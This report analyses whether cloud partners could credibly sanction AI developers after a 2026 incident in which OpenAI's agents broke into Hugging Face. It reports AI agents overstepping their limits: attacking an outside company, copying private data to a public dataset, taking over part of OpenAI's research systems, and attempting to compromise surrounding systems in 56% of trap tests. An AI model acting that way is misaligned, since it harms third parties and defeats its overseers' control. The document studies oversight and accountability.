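The only known public criticism by a partner came from Microsoft. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, told the *Financial Times* that the attack was a warning signal and that such powerful tools needed extreme care, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人谈OpenAI“失控”事件* (2026). He mentioned no consequence for OpenAI. Microsoft was launching its own security model at the time, and said that the model, combined with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, beat the best security products of OpenAI and Anthropic on a leading benchmark. Microsoft said its own models could handle 90% of users' tasks, but it still used OpenAI's for the hardest ones.

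Microsoft and Amazon kept selling the GPT-5.6 family, which includes one of the models involved. An unreleased research model led the attack, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. Both companies had put GPT-5.6 on sale on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face. Microsoft (2026) still described it as generally available when it updated its announcement on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

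On 11 August, Amazon expanded its range by offering eligible customers two OpenAI services for security work, one of them based on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its own security teams were already using both, according to Amazon (2026). Two weeks later it added the two smaller GPT-5.6 models to GovCloud, its service for US government work (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

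The partners had a reasonable argument for continuing. OpenAI found in tests that running a model with ChatGPT's software and instructions could cut the rate at which it tried to compromise the systems around it by more than a hundredfold. But businesses that use GPT-5.6 Sol through Azure or AWS usually supply their own software and instructions, so they might not get the whole reduction, though they would still benefit from some of OpenAI's other protections.

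A search found no suspension, delayed launch, new condition or audit request by a cloud partner. The search covered announcements by OpenAI and the partners, and news reports on Microsoft's and Amazon's reactions. It did not cover company filings, earnings calls or reports on Google's reaction, so it is fairly weak evidence that no partner acted. In its August account, OpenAI names the outsiders who examined the incident as CrowdStrike (a security company), METR and Redwood, none of which is a cloud company.

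### Who limited GPT-6 Astra

In September the partners had an obvious opportunity to use their mildest sanction, delaying a launch. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

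| Seller | Start of sales | Access | Who set the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 September | Selected organisations first, then paying customers; advanced security work for a few testers | OpenAI |
| Microsoft | 3 September | A "Limited Access Program", then general availability by 14 September | Microsoft did not say |
| Amazon | 8 September | General availability from the start | Amazon announced no limits of its own |

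OpenAI itself chose the most important restriction, which was to reserve Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. It planned to extend access later through Daybreak, its programme for security work. Organisations in Daybreak also received the ordinary version first, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Microsoft was probably following OpenAI's plan rather than taking a precaution of its own. Its programme opened on the day of OpenAI's limited release, and Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra* promised wider access "over the coming days", almost the same schedule that OpenAI had announced for its own customers. Under the stricter of two possible readings of the Azure-first rule in their contract, Microsoft could have kept Astra off every cloud by refusing to launch it. Instead, it launched the model on the first day and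 soon added it to its Copilot assistant. On 22 September, *GPT-6 Astra, Sol, and Luna for production AI agents in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) promoted the model for agents in everyday business use.

Both partners relied on OpenAI's own safety tests. Microsoft repeated OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model, meaning the one that most closely follows what its developers and users intend, and said OpenAI planned to publish the supporting tests. Microsoft also told customers that its security controls "do not eliminate risk" and that each organisation remained responsible for choosing its own controls. It did not mention a joint review with OpenAI like the one it had described to the British government in 2023, though one may have taken place.

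OpenAI's test results were encouraging. It set traps that imitated the conditions of the July attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards in customers' versions, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In another set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. But a partner deciding whether to trust OpenAI after July would have wanted someone else to run these tests, because OpenAI had misjudged its own safeguards.

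Amazon also made it harder to check on Astra after the launch. HKU SPACE's *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces a blog post in which Amazon promised that even its operators could not see customers' requests or the model's answers. Customers do not have to share their data with OpenAI either. This protects a hospital or a bank that sends confidential records to the model, but it also makes Amazon depend on OpenAI's automated safeguards to detect when a customer or the model itself does something dangerous. Those safeguards run inside Amazon's service and can stop suspicious activity.

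### The developers' own pauses

OpenAI restrained itself far more than any partner publicly did. It locked away the research model that had led the attack and paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It also now requires staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most serious alerts about a model's behaviour, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

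These measures dealt with the cause of the attack, which most of a partner's sanctions could not have reached. No partner sold the research model, because OpenAI had never meant to release it. Delaying a launch, limiting a model or stopping reselling would have hurt OpenAI's sales while the research model kept running, and withholding an instalment would have been just as indirect. Only the company hosting OpenAI's research could have stopped the model itself, by switching off machines, and it would have had to know which ones. OpenAI's August account does not identify that company.

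OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to pause, since its agents had taken over part of its research systems and could have done so again. A cloud partner that could rely on a minimum commitment would probably not have objected. The pause delayed OpenAI's research, and the company said the delays were significant.

One weakness of a voluntary pause is that the developer decides when it ends. OpenAI wrote the new safety requirements and judged that it had met them. Its outside investigators had limited time and scope. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). METR took no payment for the work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the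 events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the warning signs OpenAI had missed in the preceding weeks, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists among the main findings of OpenAI's own report.

METR has since called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. A large cloud partner could make both practices a condition of its next contract. This would hurt the partner far less than ending the relationship, and the developer would find it hard to object in public.

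Anthropic also chose to pause some of its training, and OpenAI later chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, the model due to follow. Outside pressure came from inquiries by the FTC, the US Senate and Australia's parliament. A cloud partner lacks the FTC's power to demand internal documents and sees only what its contract provides for or the developer chooses to share.

### Reasons to stay quiet

The partners may have kept quiet partly because OpenAI had already acted. Its pause and repairs reduced H, the future harm a partner expects from doing nothing. In the earlier invented example, repairs that removed nine-tenths of H would leave $0.5 billion, less than the $1 billion cost of a one-quarter delay. A partner that doubted the repairs would need its own evidence to justify acting.

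Microsoft also had financial reasons not to delay Astra on Azure. It took in $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter that included the attack, and a delay would have sent customers to AWS or to OpenAI itself.

One of Google's own models had entered an outside system, so if Google had demanded an audit of OpenAI or Anthropic, journalists and regulators would have asked for the same audit of Gemini. This could explain why Google would stay silent, but not why Amazon or Microsoft would, since they were not among the four developers involved.

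Public criticism can also create legal risk for the critic. If a cloud company calls a developer unsafe but keeps selling its models, the victim of a later break-in could use that statement against the company in court. Saying nothing or dropping the models would be safer, but dropping them is expensive. Suleyman avoided the problem by drawing a general lesson about powerful AI.

The partners may also have applied pressure in private. Microsoft or Amazon could have asked OpenAI for extra tests, and some of Astra's new safeguards could be the result. Nothing published supports this, but little would be public if it had happened, since OpenAI's contracts are confidential and neither side would gain by announcing a dispute. Private pressure might fix one developer's safeguards, but it would do little to deter other developers, who would not hear about it. For the same reason, it would not earn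 the partner a reputation that makes its later threats believable.

### Hugging Face as a distributor

Hugging Face had more reason to punish OpenAI than any partner did. Developers use its site to distribute models to programmers and businesses, so in principle it could have refused to carry anything from OpenAI until an independent investigator confirmed the repairs. OpenAI can sell its main models without Hugging Face, so the loss would have been small, but a refusal by the victim would have attracted attention.

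OpenAI and Hugging Face cooperated. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role in the incident under a headline about the two companies partnering to address it. Hugging Face needed OpenAI's records to find out what the agents had done on its servers, so an open dispute might have left Hugging Face less safe in the short term.

In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. Nvidia makes most of the processors AI companies use to train their models, and it is an investor in OpenAI. Before the sale, Hugging Face would have lost very little from a sanction that damaged OpenAI. Under Nvidia's ownership, such a sanction would reduce the value of Nvidia's investment and could upset one of the largest users of its processors. Hugging Face would then have much the same reasons for restraint as Microsoft and Amazon.

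## Cases in which cloud companies cut off a customer or held back a model

Microsoft and Amazon kept selling OpenAI's models after the break-ins of July 2026, but they have been tougher on other customers. Amazon stopped hosting a social network within days of a riot. Microsoft switched off some services to a military unit, and it kept another AI developer's new model out of general sale for months. All three customers almost certainly paid far less than OpenAI or Anthropic, whose contracts with a single cloud company can exceed $100 billion. The cases therefore show that a cloud company can cut off a customer or hold back a model, but they are weaker evidence that it would do so to its largest customers.

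### What AWS's standard terms allow

Ordinary AWS customers accept a customer agreement and an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. The policy that AWS (2021) published in July 2021 forbids fraud, violating other people's rights and encouraging "violence, terrorism, or other serious harm", among other things. Customers are also responsible for what their own users do, and must immediately cut off any user they learn has broken the rules.

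AWS can act very quickly against a customer. The table combines AWS's suspension clause, as copied by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, with a separate AWS rule on forbidden content. Its examples are invented.

| Ground for acting | How fast AWS may act | How an AI developer might trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or to anyone else | Immediately, on giving notice | Its agents escape from a test and attack another company |
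| The customer's use could harm AWS's systems or another AWS customer | Immediately, on giving notice | Its agents get into another customer's data |
| The customer or one of its users is in material breach of the agreement | Immediately, on giving notice | It refuses to cut off a user who is writing malicious software with its model |
| The customer's content breaks the law or AWS's rules | After two business days, if the customer has not removed it | It stores stolen data on AWS |

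If OpenAI had been running its July tests on AWS under these terms, the attack on Hugging Face would have met the first condition. AWS would have needed only to reach a reasonable judgement about the risk, without proving that OpenAI meant harm or had broken a promise.

AWS may also suspend "any portion or all" of a customer's services. It could have stopped the machines running the tests and kept the ones serving paying users running. AWS can therefore withdraw hosting in small steps more easily than the earlier list of five sanctions implies. A developer could doubt that AWS would evict it but still believe that AWS would shut down one research cluster for a week. If the customer has not fixed the problem after 30 days, AWS may end the agreement.

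AWS's terms are much less useful against a developer that breaks its own published commitments. If a developer released a model without running a test it had promised, it would probably not have broken any of AWS's rules, and AWS could act only once it had reason to think the model put someone at risk. It is also unknown whether Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic include these clauses.

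### Amazon's suspension of Parler

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, had a reported 15 million accounts and moderated posts loosely. Amazon told the company several times that its users' posts broke Amazon's acceptable use policy. Parler did not deny this but said it was working on the problem, according to *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services* on Eric Goldman's blog.

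AWS suspended Parler on 10 January 2021, four days after a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol. Parler sued, claiming that Amazon had broken its contract, violated competition law and unlawfully interfered with its business. It said that Amazon had acted for political reasons and that the suspension favoured Twitter, a larger rival.

On 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She thought Parler was unlikely to prove either its breach of contract claim or its competition claim, and said it was "not a close call" (The Westerner, *Parler loses bid to require Amazon to restore service*, 2021). She called the evidence for the competition claim "dwindlingly slight" (SiliconANGLE, *Parler stays offline after judge blocks attempt to reinstate it on Amazon*, 2021). She also rejected the idea that the public interest required Amazon to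 host "abusive, violent content" so soon after the riot (Legal IT Insider, *Judge denies Parler’s request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*).

Parler depended on Amazon far more than Amazon depended on Parler, which was one of its many customers. Eleven days after Amazon cut it off, Parler had little more than a bare-bones website, which relied on a Russian-owned service, according to *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021).

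Amazon had apparently tolerated the forbidden posts while it sent Parler warnings. The posts had broken the same rules before the riot, so the main change was in the harm Amazon could expect from doing nothing. If Parler's users had organised a second attack using Amazon's servers, Amazon would have faced hard questions about its earlier warnings.

The ruling is encouraging for a host that keeps records of its warnings and then acts under a written clause. But it was an early decision, and Parler could continue its lawsuit. The judge's view of the public interest depended on the violent posts. If AWS shut off Anthropic, a judge would have to consider the hospitals and banks that use Claude, and might well order Amazon to keep providing service during the dispute.

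### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was using Azure for mass surveillance of Palestinians. According to Amnesty International, the unit had collected, stored and analysed millions of civilian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank.

Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. According to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*, he wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians anywhere and had insisted on this for more than two decades.

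Microsoft cut off only some services. It did not change its cybersecurity services to Israel, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025), and it still supplied the defence ministry with other products. It therefore enforced its rule while keeping the customer, as AWS could also do under its right to suspend "any portion" of a service.

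The cut-off also came late. Microsoft announced it seven weeks after the article, and the unit seems to have moved its data out of the company's Dutch data centre within days of the article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS, according to *Guardian* extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Israeli officials told local media that they had expected the cut-off, backed up the data and suffered no damage, Lawfare reported. They had reason to play down the loss, but their account fits the reported move.

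Any large cloud company can store recorded phone calls, so a customer that needs only that can switch providers more easily than an AI developer could. With seven weeks' warning, a developer could copy its models and data to another cloud, but it probably could not replace a whole training cluster.

Microsoft also had difficulty finding out what its customer was doing. Smith cited the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services as evidence, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. Cloud companies keep such records for billing. The records can support an accusation, but in this case journalists had to make it first. A host would find it even harder to notice that a developer had skipped a safety test, because a skipped test uses no computing power.

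### The delay of Grok 4 on Azure

The closest precedent for delaying an AI model over its behaviour involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft began offering xAI's Grok 3 models on Azure in 2025, starting with a two-week free preview. In early July of that year, the Grok chatbot posted messages praising Hitler on Musk's social network, X. Musk introduced Grok 4 a few days later.

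Microsoft had been preparing to sell Grok 4 on Azure when the posts alarmed people inside the company. According to *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, a Verge report based on unnamed sources, Microsoft staff spent July adversarially testing the model. Microsoft normally puts OpenAI's new models on Azure the day they are released, and it had quickly added models from Meta and Mistral. In early August, however, it had still not announced a date for Grok 4, according to Dataconomy (2025), and only selected customers could try it.

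Microsoft put Grok 4 on general sale at the end of September, nearly three months after xAI released it. Tom's Hardware described the models on offer as available worldwide, "seemingly with no restrictions". Microsoft said it had evaluated Grok 4 for responsible use. According to Particle.news' *Microsoft Launches xAI’s Grok 4 on Azure AI Foundry for Enterprise Use*, Microsoft switched on its own content filters by default and advised customers to add safeguards suited to their business.

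Microsoft has not published what its testers found or whether xAI changed the model in response. The contrast with other developers' models suggests that the posts contributed to the delay, though part of it may have been ordinary preparation. Microsoft tested the model, then offered it to a small group of customers, then put it on general sale with filters, as one would expect of a careful reseller.

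The delay did Microsoft little harm, because it had no large investment in xAI to protect and its customers could use OpenAI's models while they waited. Grok was also a small business. Even in May 2026, an analyst estimated that it earned less than $1 billion a year (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). By contrast, Microsoft launched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the day it was released, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. Grok's posts were offensive, but OpenAI's failure was more dangerous. OpenAI's repairs explain some of the difference in treatment, and Microsoft's income from OpenAI probably explains much of the rest.

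In early 2026 Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, as well as images of minors, and regulators in Europe, Asia and the United States opened investigations, according to Euronews (2026). Microsoft was nevertheless also offering a newer xAI model by August, described in its catalogue entry, Microsoft's *Grok 4.6*. That model produces only text, so it could not generate such images. Microsoft may have judged each model separately, which is sensible for a seller but gives a developer little reason to fear that one product's failure will hurt its others.

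### OpenAI's threat to Cursor

In August 2026 OpenAI threatened to drop one of its distributors, the popular programming tool Cursor. Cursor had offered OpenAI's models for nearly four years when SpaceX bought it for $60 billion. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end the contract, proposed 12 November as the last day, and said it would give Cursor no new models in the meantime.

In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It accused Twitter of breaking its contract with OpenAI after Musk took over, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. OpenAI's main complaint was about a competitor copying its technology, but it also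 cited safety, writing that it now had a new level of accountability for how customers used Astra.

Under its contract with Cursor, OpenAI could cancel only within a limited period after Cursor changed owners. This solved two of the problems Schelling described. Everyone can see whether a company has been sold, so the two sides could not argue about whether the condition had been met. The right would also expire, so OpenAI could not keep putting off the decision in the hope that SpaceX would behave. A cloud company could ask for a similar right after a safety incident, such as 60 days to cancel if a developer's system breaks into someone else's network.

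OpenAI did not carry out its threat to cut off Cursor. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed Cursor as Grok Build. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, SpaceX accepted stronger protections on how it could use the models and their output, and OpenAI agreed to offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, in Grok Build. Neither company disclosed the price or described the protections.

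It is hard to tell who gave way. OpenAI got new terms that it said were stronger, so the threat may have worked without a cut-off. But it also let its deadline pass without a deal, which gives partners less reason to take the next one seriously. TechCrunch, which Clubic cites, guessed that OpenAI did not want to lose revenue from a popular tool before going public, and that SpaceX wanted OpenAI as a data centre customer. Neither company has confirmed this.

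OpenAI does seem to have carried out the smaller part of its threat. It released Astra in September, and Cursor's users apparently had to wait until December for the GPT-6 models. OpenAI lost some sales by withholding new models but kept the income from the older ones, while SpaceX's $60 billion purchase fell behind rival programming tools. Withholding new models was probably the more useful of the two sanctions. A developer can use it against a reseller more easily than a reseller can use it against a developer, because the developer controls when new models appear.

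### Musk's condition for Anthropic

SpaceX is also a cloud company, and Musk has publicly attached a condition to its largest known hosting deal, the lease of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. In May 2026, after the lease, he wrote on X that SpaceX would provide computing to AI companies that took the right steps to make sure AI was "good for humanity". He added that SpaceX could take the machines back if a customer's AI did things that "harm humanity". *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the text.

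No published contract term supports the statement. The companies left it out of their announcement, and SpaceX has not filed the contracts. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told investors about ending the agreements, and neither description includes a condition about harm.

The "harm humanity" condition would be a poor deterrent even if it were in the contract, because the phrase could mean almost anything. Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. The condition resembles OpenAI's old right to declare that it had reached AGI, because in both cases the party that decides whether the condition is met benefits if it is. Musk sells a competing chatbot and had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, so Anthropic could lose its machines even if it behaved well.

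SpaceX's right to end its agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice does not depend on any harm, but SpaceX cannot use it yet. Originally, either side could give notice after the first three months, so the earliest exit was around November 2026. The companies later amended the agreements, and Anthropic's payments are to rise from $1.25 billion a month to about $3.1 billion. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), neither side can now give notice until fixed periods end in January and March 2027. SpaceX could take the machines back between April and June 2027 at the earliest, which is far too slow to stop a dangerous model.

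Musk gave a commercial reason for wanting a short lease, saying in May that SpaceX might need the capacity back if computing became very scarce (Jain, 2026, *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*). In June SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily redeploy the machines to other customers or its own models. It had an interest in saying so, because it was arguing that it did not depend heavily on Anthropic and so did not have to publish the contracts.

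By the third quarter a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion. SpaceX could probably find other tenants while processors are scarce, but finding enough to pay $3.1 billion a month would take time. In November, after an unconfirmed report claimed that the deal would end by mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. He did not mention harm to humanity, according to the account Infobae relayed.

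## Which partners could carry out a threat, and which lesser sanctions they have

Microsoft held back Grok 4 and Amazon shut off Parler at very little cost to themselves. If they cut off OpenAI or Anthropic, they would lose billions of dollars a year in cloud revenue and risk shareholdings worth far more.

| | Microsoft–OpenAI | Amazon–Anthropic | Google–Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business at stake | About $40 billion a year at the latest quarter's rate | At least $110.0 billion to April 2036, about $11 billion a year | At least $121.3 billion to July 2033, about $16.5 billion a year |
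| Partner's stake | 24%, worth roughly $200 billion (estimate) | 14.7%, or 23.8% with all notes converted; $386 billion with the notes in early December | 13.7%; about $200 billion at the first trading price |
| Partner's substitute model | Its own MAI models, Anthropic's Claude, and a licence to OpenAI's models to 2032 | Its own models and OpenAI's | Gemini |
| Developer's other clouds | Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave | Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale, Lambda | Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale, Lambda |
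| Public safety condition | None on OpenAI; "appropriate safety guardrails" on Microsoft's use of post-AGI models | None; remaining funding depends on computing capacity | None; remaining funding depends on revenue |

Microsoft has the largest yearly income to lose. Bishop (2026) pointed out in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft more in the September quarter than any one of Xbox, search and advertising, or Windows licences and Surface devices. Amazon has the smallest yearly income to lose and by far the largest stake. Google has the best substitute, Gemini, which it already sells to the same customers.

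The last row is nearly empty, and the wider set of contracts gives no reason to expect more. Tom's Hardware summarised the grounds on which Anthropic could leave nine of its largest computing deals. They include default, late delivery, an unrepaired breach and, for the supplier Lambda, failure to secure a building lease in time. None concerns safety, but the summary mostly covers Anthropic's rights and includes little about the suppliers'.

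### The test with real figures

A threat to leave is believable only if the harm a partner expects from staying (H) exceeds its cost of leaving (L). Neither figure is public, so the estimates below depend on several assumptions. The first is that a developer would lose a tenth of its value if its partner left. Three-quarters of Microsoft's income from OpenAI is assumed to be rent and the rest revenue share, a tenth of which Microsoft would lose as OpenAI's sales fell. Amazon and Google are each assumed to handle a third of the Claude sales made through the three clouds and to keep a third of the price. Half of those customers are assumed to stay with their cloud and buy another model. The estimates leave out the cost of replacing models in the partners' own products because there is no good basis for a figure.

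| Estimates for the first year, $ billion | Microsoft–OpenAI | Amazon–Anthropic | Google–Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent from the developer | 30 | 11 | 16.5 |
| Rent not recovered if new tenants replace 90% of it | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Lost resale fees or revenue share | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Fall in the value of the stake | 20 | 39 | 20 |
| **L** | **24** | **42** | **24** |
| L if new tenants replace only half the rent | 36 | 47 | 30 |

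On these figures, leaving would be worthwhile for Microsoft or Google only if it averted about $24 billion of expected harm, and for Amazon only if it averted $42 billion. For Microsoft, a one-in-ten chance of a $240 billion bill would be enough. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not produce a bill near that size, and Microsoft's net profit in the same quarter rose 32% from a year earlier, according to Infobae. H concerns future harm, and a second attack could be worse. But if there were a one-in-twenty chance that courts would hold Microsoft liable for $50 billion, H would be $2.5 billion, about a tenth of L.

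The stake accounts for more than four-fifths of L in all three cases. Without it, Amazon's first-year loss would be about $3 billion and the other two companies' about $4 billion, and a serious safety breach could plausibly cost that much. The assumed 10% fall in share price is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on it, because even a 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon nearly $4 billion, more than the H in the example.

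A cloud company with little or no stake in a developer could therefore threaten it more believably than its largest backers can. Microsoft is roughly in this position with Anthropic. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Microsoft invested $5 billion in Anthropic and bought more shares in the private sale in November. Microsoft still has much less at stake in Anthropic than in OpenAI. Its threat would also hurt Anthropic less, because Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft is only about 5% of its total commitments.

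### What the freed machines would earn

A cloud company would lose less than headlines about contracts worth more than $100 billion suggest, because it could rent the machines to someone else. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in September that the industry was in "a huge shortage of the power and labour" needed to meet demand, Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion*. The chief executive of Modal, which sells computing power, told them that Anthropic was "gobbling up a lot of the capacity".

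A cloud company that evicted a long-term tenant during a shortage could rent the machines to new tenants at short-term prices. Those tenants might pay more, as Anthropic did for short-term capacity in the third quarter. The evicted developer would still need machines, so it would outbid other tenants elsewhere, and some of them would move to the cloud it had left.

Trainium chips are harder to re-let than standard processors, so Amazon's true gap is probably wider than the 10% in the table.

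The shortage could also end before Amazon's contract does in 2036. If a glut arrived soon after a break and Amazon never replaced half of its $110 billion minimum, it would lose $55 billion, more than the assumed fall in its stake. Google would lose about $61 billion. Both could reduce their losses by cancelling data centres they had not yet built.

The shortage also strengthens the partner's threat by making eviction worse for the developer. Muppidi and Huang reported that Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. Anthropic could not quickly find a gigawatt to replace what Amazon supplies. A partner that wants new safety terms should therefore ask for them while machines are scarce, probably when the developer needs its next block of capacity.

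### One cloud or all three

Amazon, Google and Microsoft together brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. Anthropic has not published the split, but if it were even, each cloud would have brought in about $2.6 billion, or 16% of revenue. If one cloud stopped selling Claude, some of its customers would buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through another cloud, so losing one partner would cost Anthropic much less than 48% of its revenue.

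A threat by all three partners to leave at once would be more frightening, because customers would have no other large cloud to turn to and Anthropic would lose most of its machines. But it would be even less believable, because a joint exit would also be much more expensive for the partners. If it halved Anthropic's value, Amazon would lose about $193 billion and Google about $100 billion.

A cloud partner can impose a smaller sanction by keeping a new model out of its catalogue. If a cloud that accounts for 16% of Anthropic's sales did this for a 13-week quarter, Anthropic would lose at most what it would lose by delaying the model everywhere for two weeks. If all three clouds did it, the equivalent delay would be about six weeks. By threatening this, one cloud could probably persuade Anthropic to finish a test that takes a few days, and all three might persuade it to spend a month repairing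 a fault.

Competition law is a serious obstacle to such an agreement. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are most hostile to a joint refusal to deal when the companies control something a competitor needs. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell models that compete with Claude, and Anthropic needs their machines.

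A good motive is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dressmakers had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The US Supreme Court ruled that the copying did not excuse the refusal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, but the Court refused to weigh that claim against the loss of competition.

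The three cloud providers have safer ways to reach a similar result. Each could independently require the same published test, as long as none sought assurances from the others. They could also help an outside body write a standard, although competitors can capture such a body. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a case against a maker of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires. The company and its allies had packed a fire-safety association's meeting to keep a rival's plastic conduit out of the association's code.

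The safest route is a government rule that applies to every cloud company. Regulators can also say in advance which agreements they will tolerate, as the UK's Competition and Markets Authority did in 2023 for agreements on environmental goals. Anthropic might support a common rule. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the company would voluntarily let outside evaluators work inside it, but would slow its development of new models only if the whole industry did.

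### Lesser sanctions, from most to least useful

**Delaying or limiting one model** passes the test most easily. If the assumptions above are right, each cloud earns roughly $4 billion a year, or $1 billion a quarter, in fees from Claude. A new model accounts for only part of that, and many customers would use an older one while they waited, so a quarter's delay would probably cost the partner a few hundred million dollars. It would barely affect the value of the partner's stake in Anthropic. Limiting a model to customers the partner has checked would cost even less. Anthropic already does this with Mythos 5.2, which it released in November only to vetted organisations, according to Observer, so it would be hard to call a similar restriction by a partner new or unreasonable.

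The only known case of a partner delaying a model as a sanction is Microsoft's delay of Grok 4, whose developer, xAI, was a small supplier to Microsoft. No partner is known to have done this to OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft briefly restricted access to GPT-6 Astra in September, but it was probably following OpenAI's own schedule.

**Reporting to the government** also demands little of the partner and can hurt the developer much more. Amazon reportedly did this in June, and Anthropic had to withdraw two models within hours of the order that followed. Reporting ranks second because the partner cannot choose the penalty or end it once the developer has fixed the problem.

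**Moving a partner's own products to a rival's model** is a believable threat because the partner may want to do it anyway. Microsoft added Claude to its office assistant in 2025 and says its own models can now handle 90% of users' tasks. It made these changes for commercial reasons, and they would do little to punish OpenAI. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue in April 2026, so OpenAI would apparently lose no direct income if Copilot dropped its models. Google's products already run on Gemini, so Google has little to move. Amazon could replace Claude in its business services, which would cost Anthropic some sales but probably not enough to change a decision about safety.

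**Withholding a funding instalment** comes last, and no partner is known to have done it over safety. Amazon still owes Anthropic up to $15 billion and Google owes it up to $20 billion, but neither has a published right to refuse payment because of a breach. Losing the money would do Anthropic little harm, since it still held most of the $141.1 billion it had raised by June 2026, according to figures quoted by thezvi. It was also raising $63 billion in debt around the time of its listing, according to Muppidi and Huang.

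This sanction could become stronger. Observer reported that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November. The company has also warned that it may need more financing sooner than it expected. If investors lost their enthusiasm for AI, an instalment of $5 billion could matter as much as Amazon's first investment did in 2023.

### Proposals to make sanctions believable

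#### Safety conditions on money

Google and Amazon could tie their remaining payments to an outside evaluator's published report on each new model. They could then refuse to pay without breaking the contract, but this would put little pressure on a developer with more than $100 billion in the bank.

Attaching a condition to rent would have more effect, because the developer pays rent every month. Broadcom's notes to Anthropic, which already carry a higher interest rate during a "Breach Period", could serve as a model. Suppose Amazon charged 5% more until Anthropic published a missing test report. On the average minimum rent of $11 billion a year, the surcharge would be $550 million a year, or about $46 million a month. That is probably more than the report would cost, but far too little to make Anthropic withdraw a profitable model.

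A surcharge is a believable threat because the partner gains by imposing it, but that gain also gives the partner a reason to claim breaches that never happened. The companies could remove this incentive by having an outside evaluator decide when the surcharge applies and by paying the money into a fund for safety research.

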